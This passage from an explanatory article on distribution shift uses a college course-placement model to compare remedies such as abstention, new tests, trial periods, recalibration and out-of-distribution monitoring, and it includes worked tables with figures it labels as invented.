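A model's uncertainty also becomes a worse guide to its errors when the data shift. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found that as covariate shift increased, abstention separated easy cases from hard ones less well, and models became confident in wrong answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on satellite images degraded by effects such as cloud and blur. With clean images, abstaining on the least confident 10% raised accuracy on the rest. As the degradation became more severe, this gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models, abstaining lowered accuracy.

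A college can instead abstain when a student is unlike anyone in the record. It could set a maximum distance to the nearest past students or a minimum number of past students from the same school. Chen and Xia show that the old pass rate is undefined for students unlike any in the record. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) uses a preset fallback whenever it detects a case outside the range of the training data, but warns that this doesn't provide general robustness. In the running example, the system would not abstain on middle scorers whose pass rate has dropped to 45%, because they closely resemble past students.

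### A new test or a trial period

When old records can't settle a case, the college can collect new evidence about the student. Suppose it gives all 400 middle scorers a supervised test of the skills that the advanced course requires. Of those who would pass the course, 80% do well on the test, and of those who would fail it, 25% do well. These figures are invented, and the two columns show what happens if the pass rate has stayed at 60% or fallen to 45%:

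| | 60% would pass | 45% would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate of those who do well on the test | 83% | 72% |
| Pass rate of those who do badly | 29% | 18% |
| Misplaced if the test decides | 88 | 91 |
| Misplaced if all enter the advanced course | 160 | 220 |
| Misplaced if all take the preparatory course | 240 | 180 |

The test supports the same decision in both cases, so the college doesn't need to know whether the pass rate has changed. But the test's two rates must stay the same, and they would change if the department raised the pass mark in the course. The invented test also predicts who will pass much better than the placement tests in the New York State colleges, which explained little of the variation in who passed.

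The college would have to supervise and mark 400 tests. It could give fewer tests by choosing only students near the cut-off or unlike those in the record, but in this example every middle scorer has the same predicted chance, so it would have no basis for choosing among them.

A trial period in the advanced course measures performance in the course itself. Glandorf, Lee and colleagues (2024) give indirect support for this approach in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction*. Using twelve years of records from a large American public university, they found that college results quickly became more useful than high-school results for predicting dropout. By the end of the second year, the AUC was 20% higher than at enrolment. But two years provide far more evidence than a trial of two or three weeks, so the study doesn't show how well such a short trial would work.

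A trial also needs spare places. If all the middle scorers start in the advanced course and half of them later move down, the college needs 700 advanced places at first and 500 afterwards. It must also keep up to 400 preparatory places open until they move, and those who move down will have missed the start of the preparatory course. But the trial gives the college some results from students it would otherwise have held back, which it cannot get by adjusting old data.

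### Choosing a remedy

In their survey of methods for covariate shift, Tamang and colleagues sort the methods partly by whether developers have labelled data from the new setting, unlabelled data or none. For a college, this depends on how far the year has advanced. The table adds the kind of shift that each remedy can handle:

| Remedy | What it needs from new students | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift |
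|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | Features | Yes, if the record includes similar students | No | No |
| Label-shift correction | Features | No, can do harm | Yes | No |
| Recalibration | Outcomes | Helps if the model is too coarse | Yes, for later cohorts | Yes, if the change lasts and groups are large |
| Refitting on recent cohorts | Outcomes | Helps if the model is too coarse | Yes, if the change lasts | Yes, if the change lasts |
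| Worst-case training | Nothing | Some gain | Only for changes like those in the record | Usually a small gain |
| Prediction sets | Features, or outcomes to renew the guarantee | Yes, with accurate weights | Needs a correction | Guarantee fails until outcomes arrive |
| Abstention | Features | Finds unfamiliar students | Mostly misses it | Misses it if the features look familiar |
| New test or trial period | New measurements | Yes | Yes | Often, but not if the course's standard has changed |

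Most of the remedies that a college can apply earliest don't handle concept shift. Importance weights and the label-shift correction, the two remedies that correct the predictions from features alone, require the college to know which kind of shift has occurred. Tamang and colleagues write that researchers have not yet agreed on how best to detect shifts in real data with many features.

Safety engineers deal with similar uncertainty by planning their response before they deploy a system. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe three parts of such a plan. Developers state the conditions under which they have shown the system to be safe, monitors check for departures from those conditions, and an update strategy sets out what people will do after an alert. A college could use its system only for students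 with at least two past scores from schools with enough past entrants, and give everyone else a placement test. It could also decide in advance how large a gap on the first mid-term exam would lead staff to offer students extra teaching or a move to the other course. These are the main options for students already in the classroom, because recalibrating or refitting the model changes only later placements.
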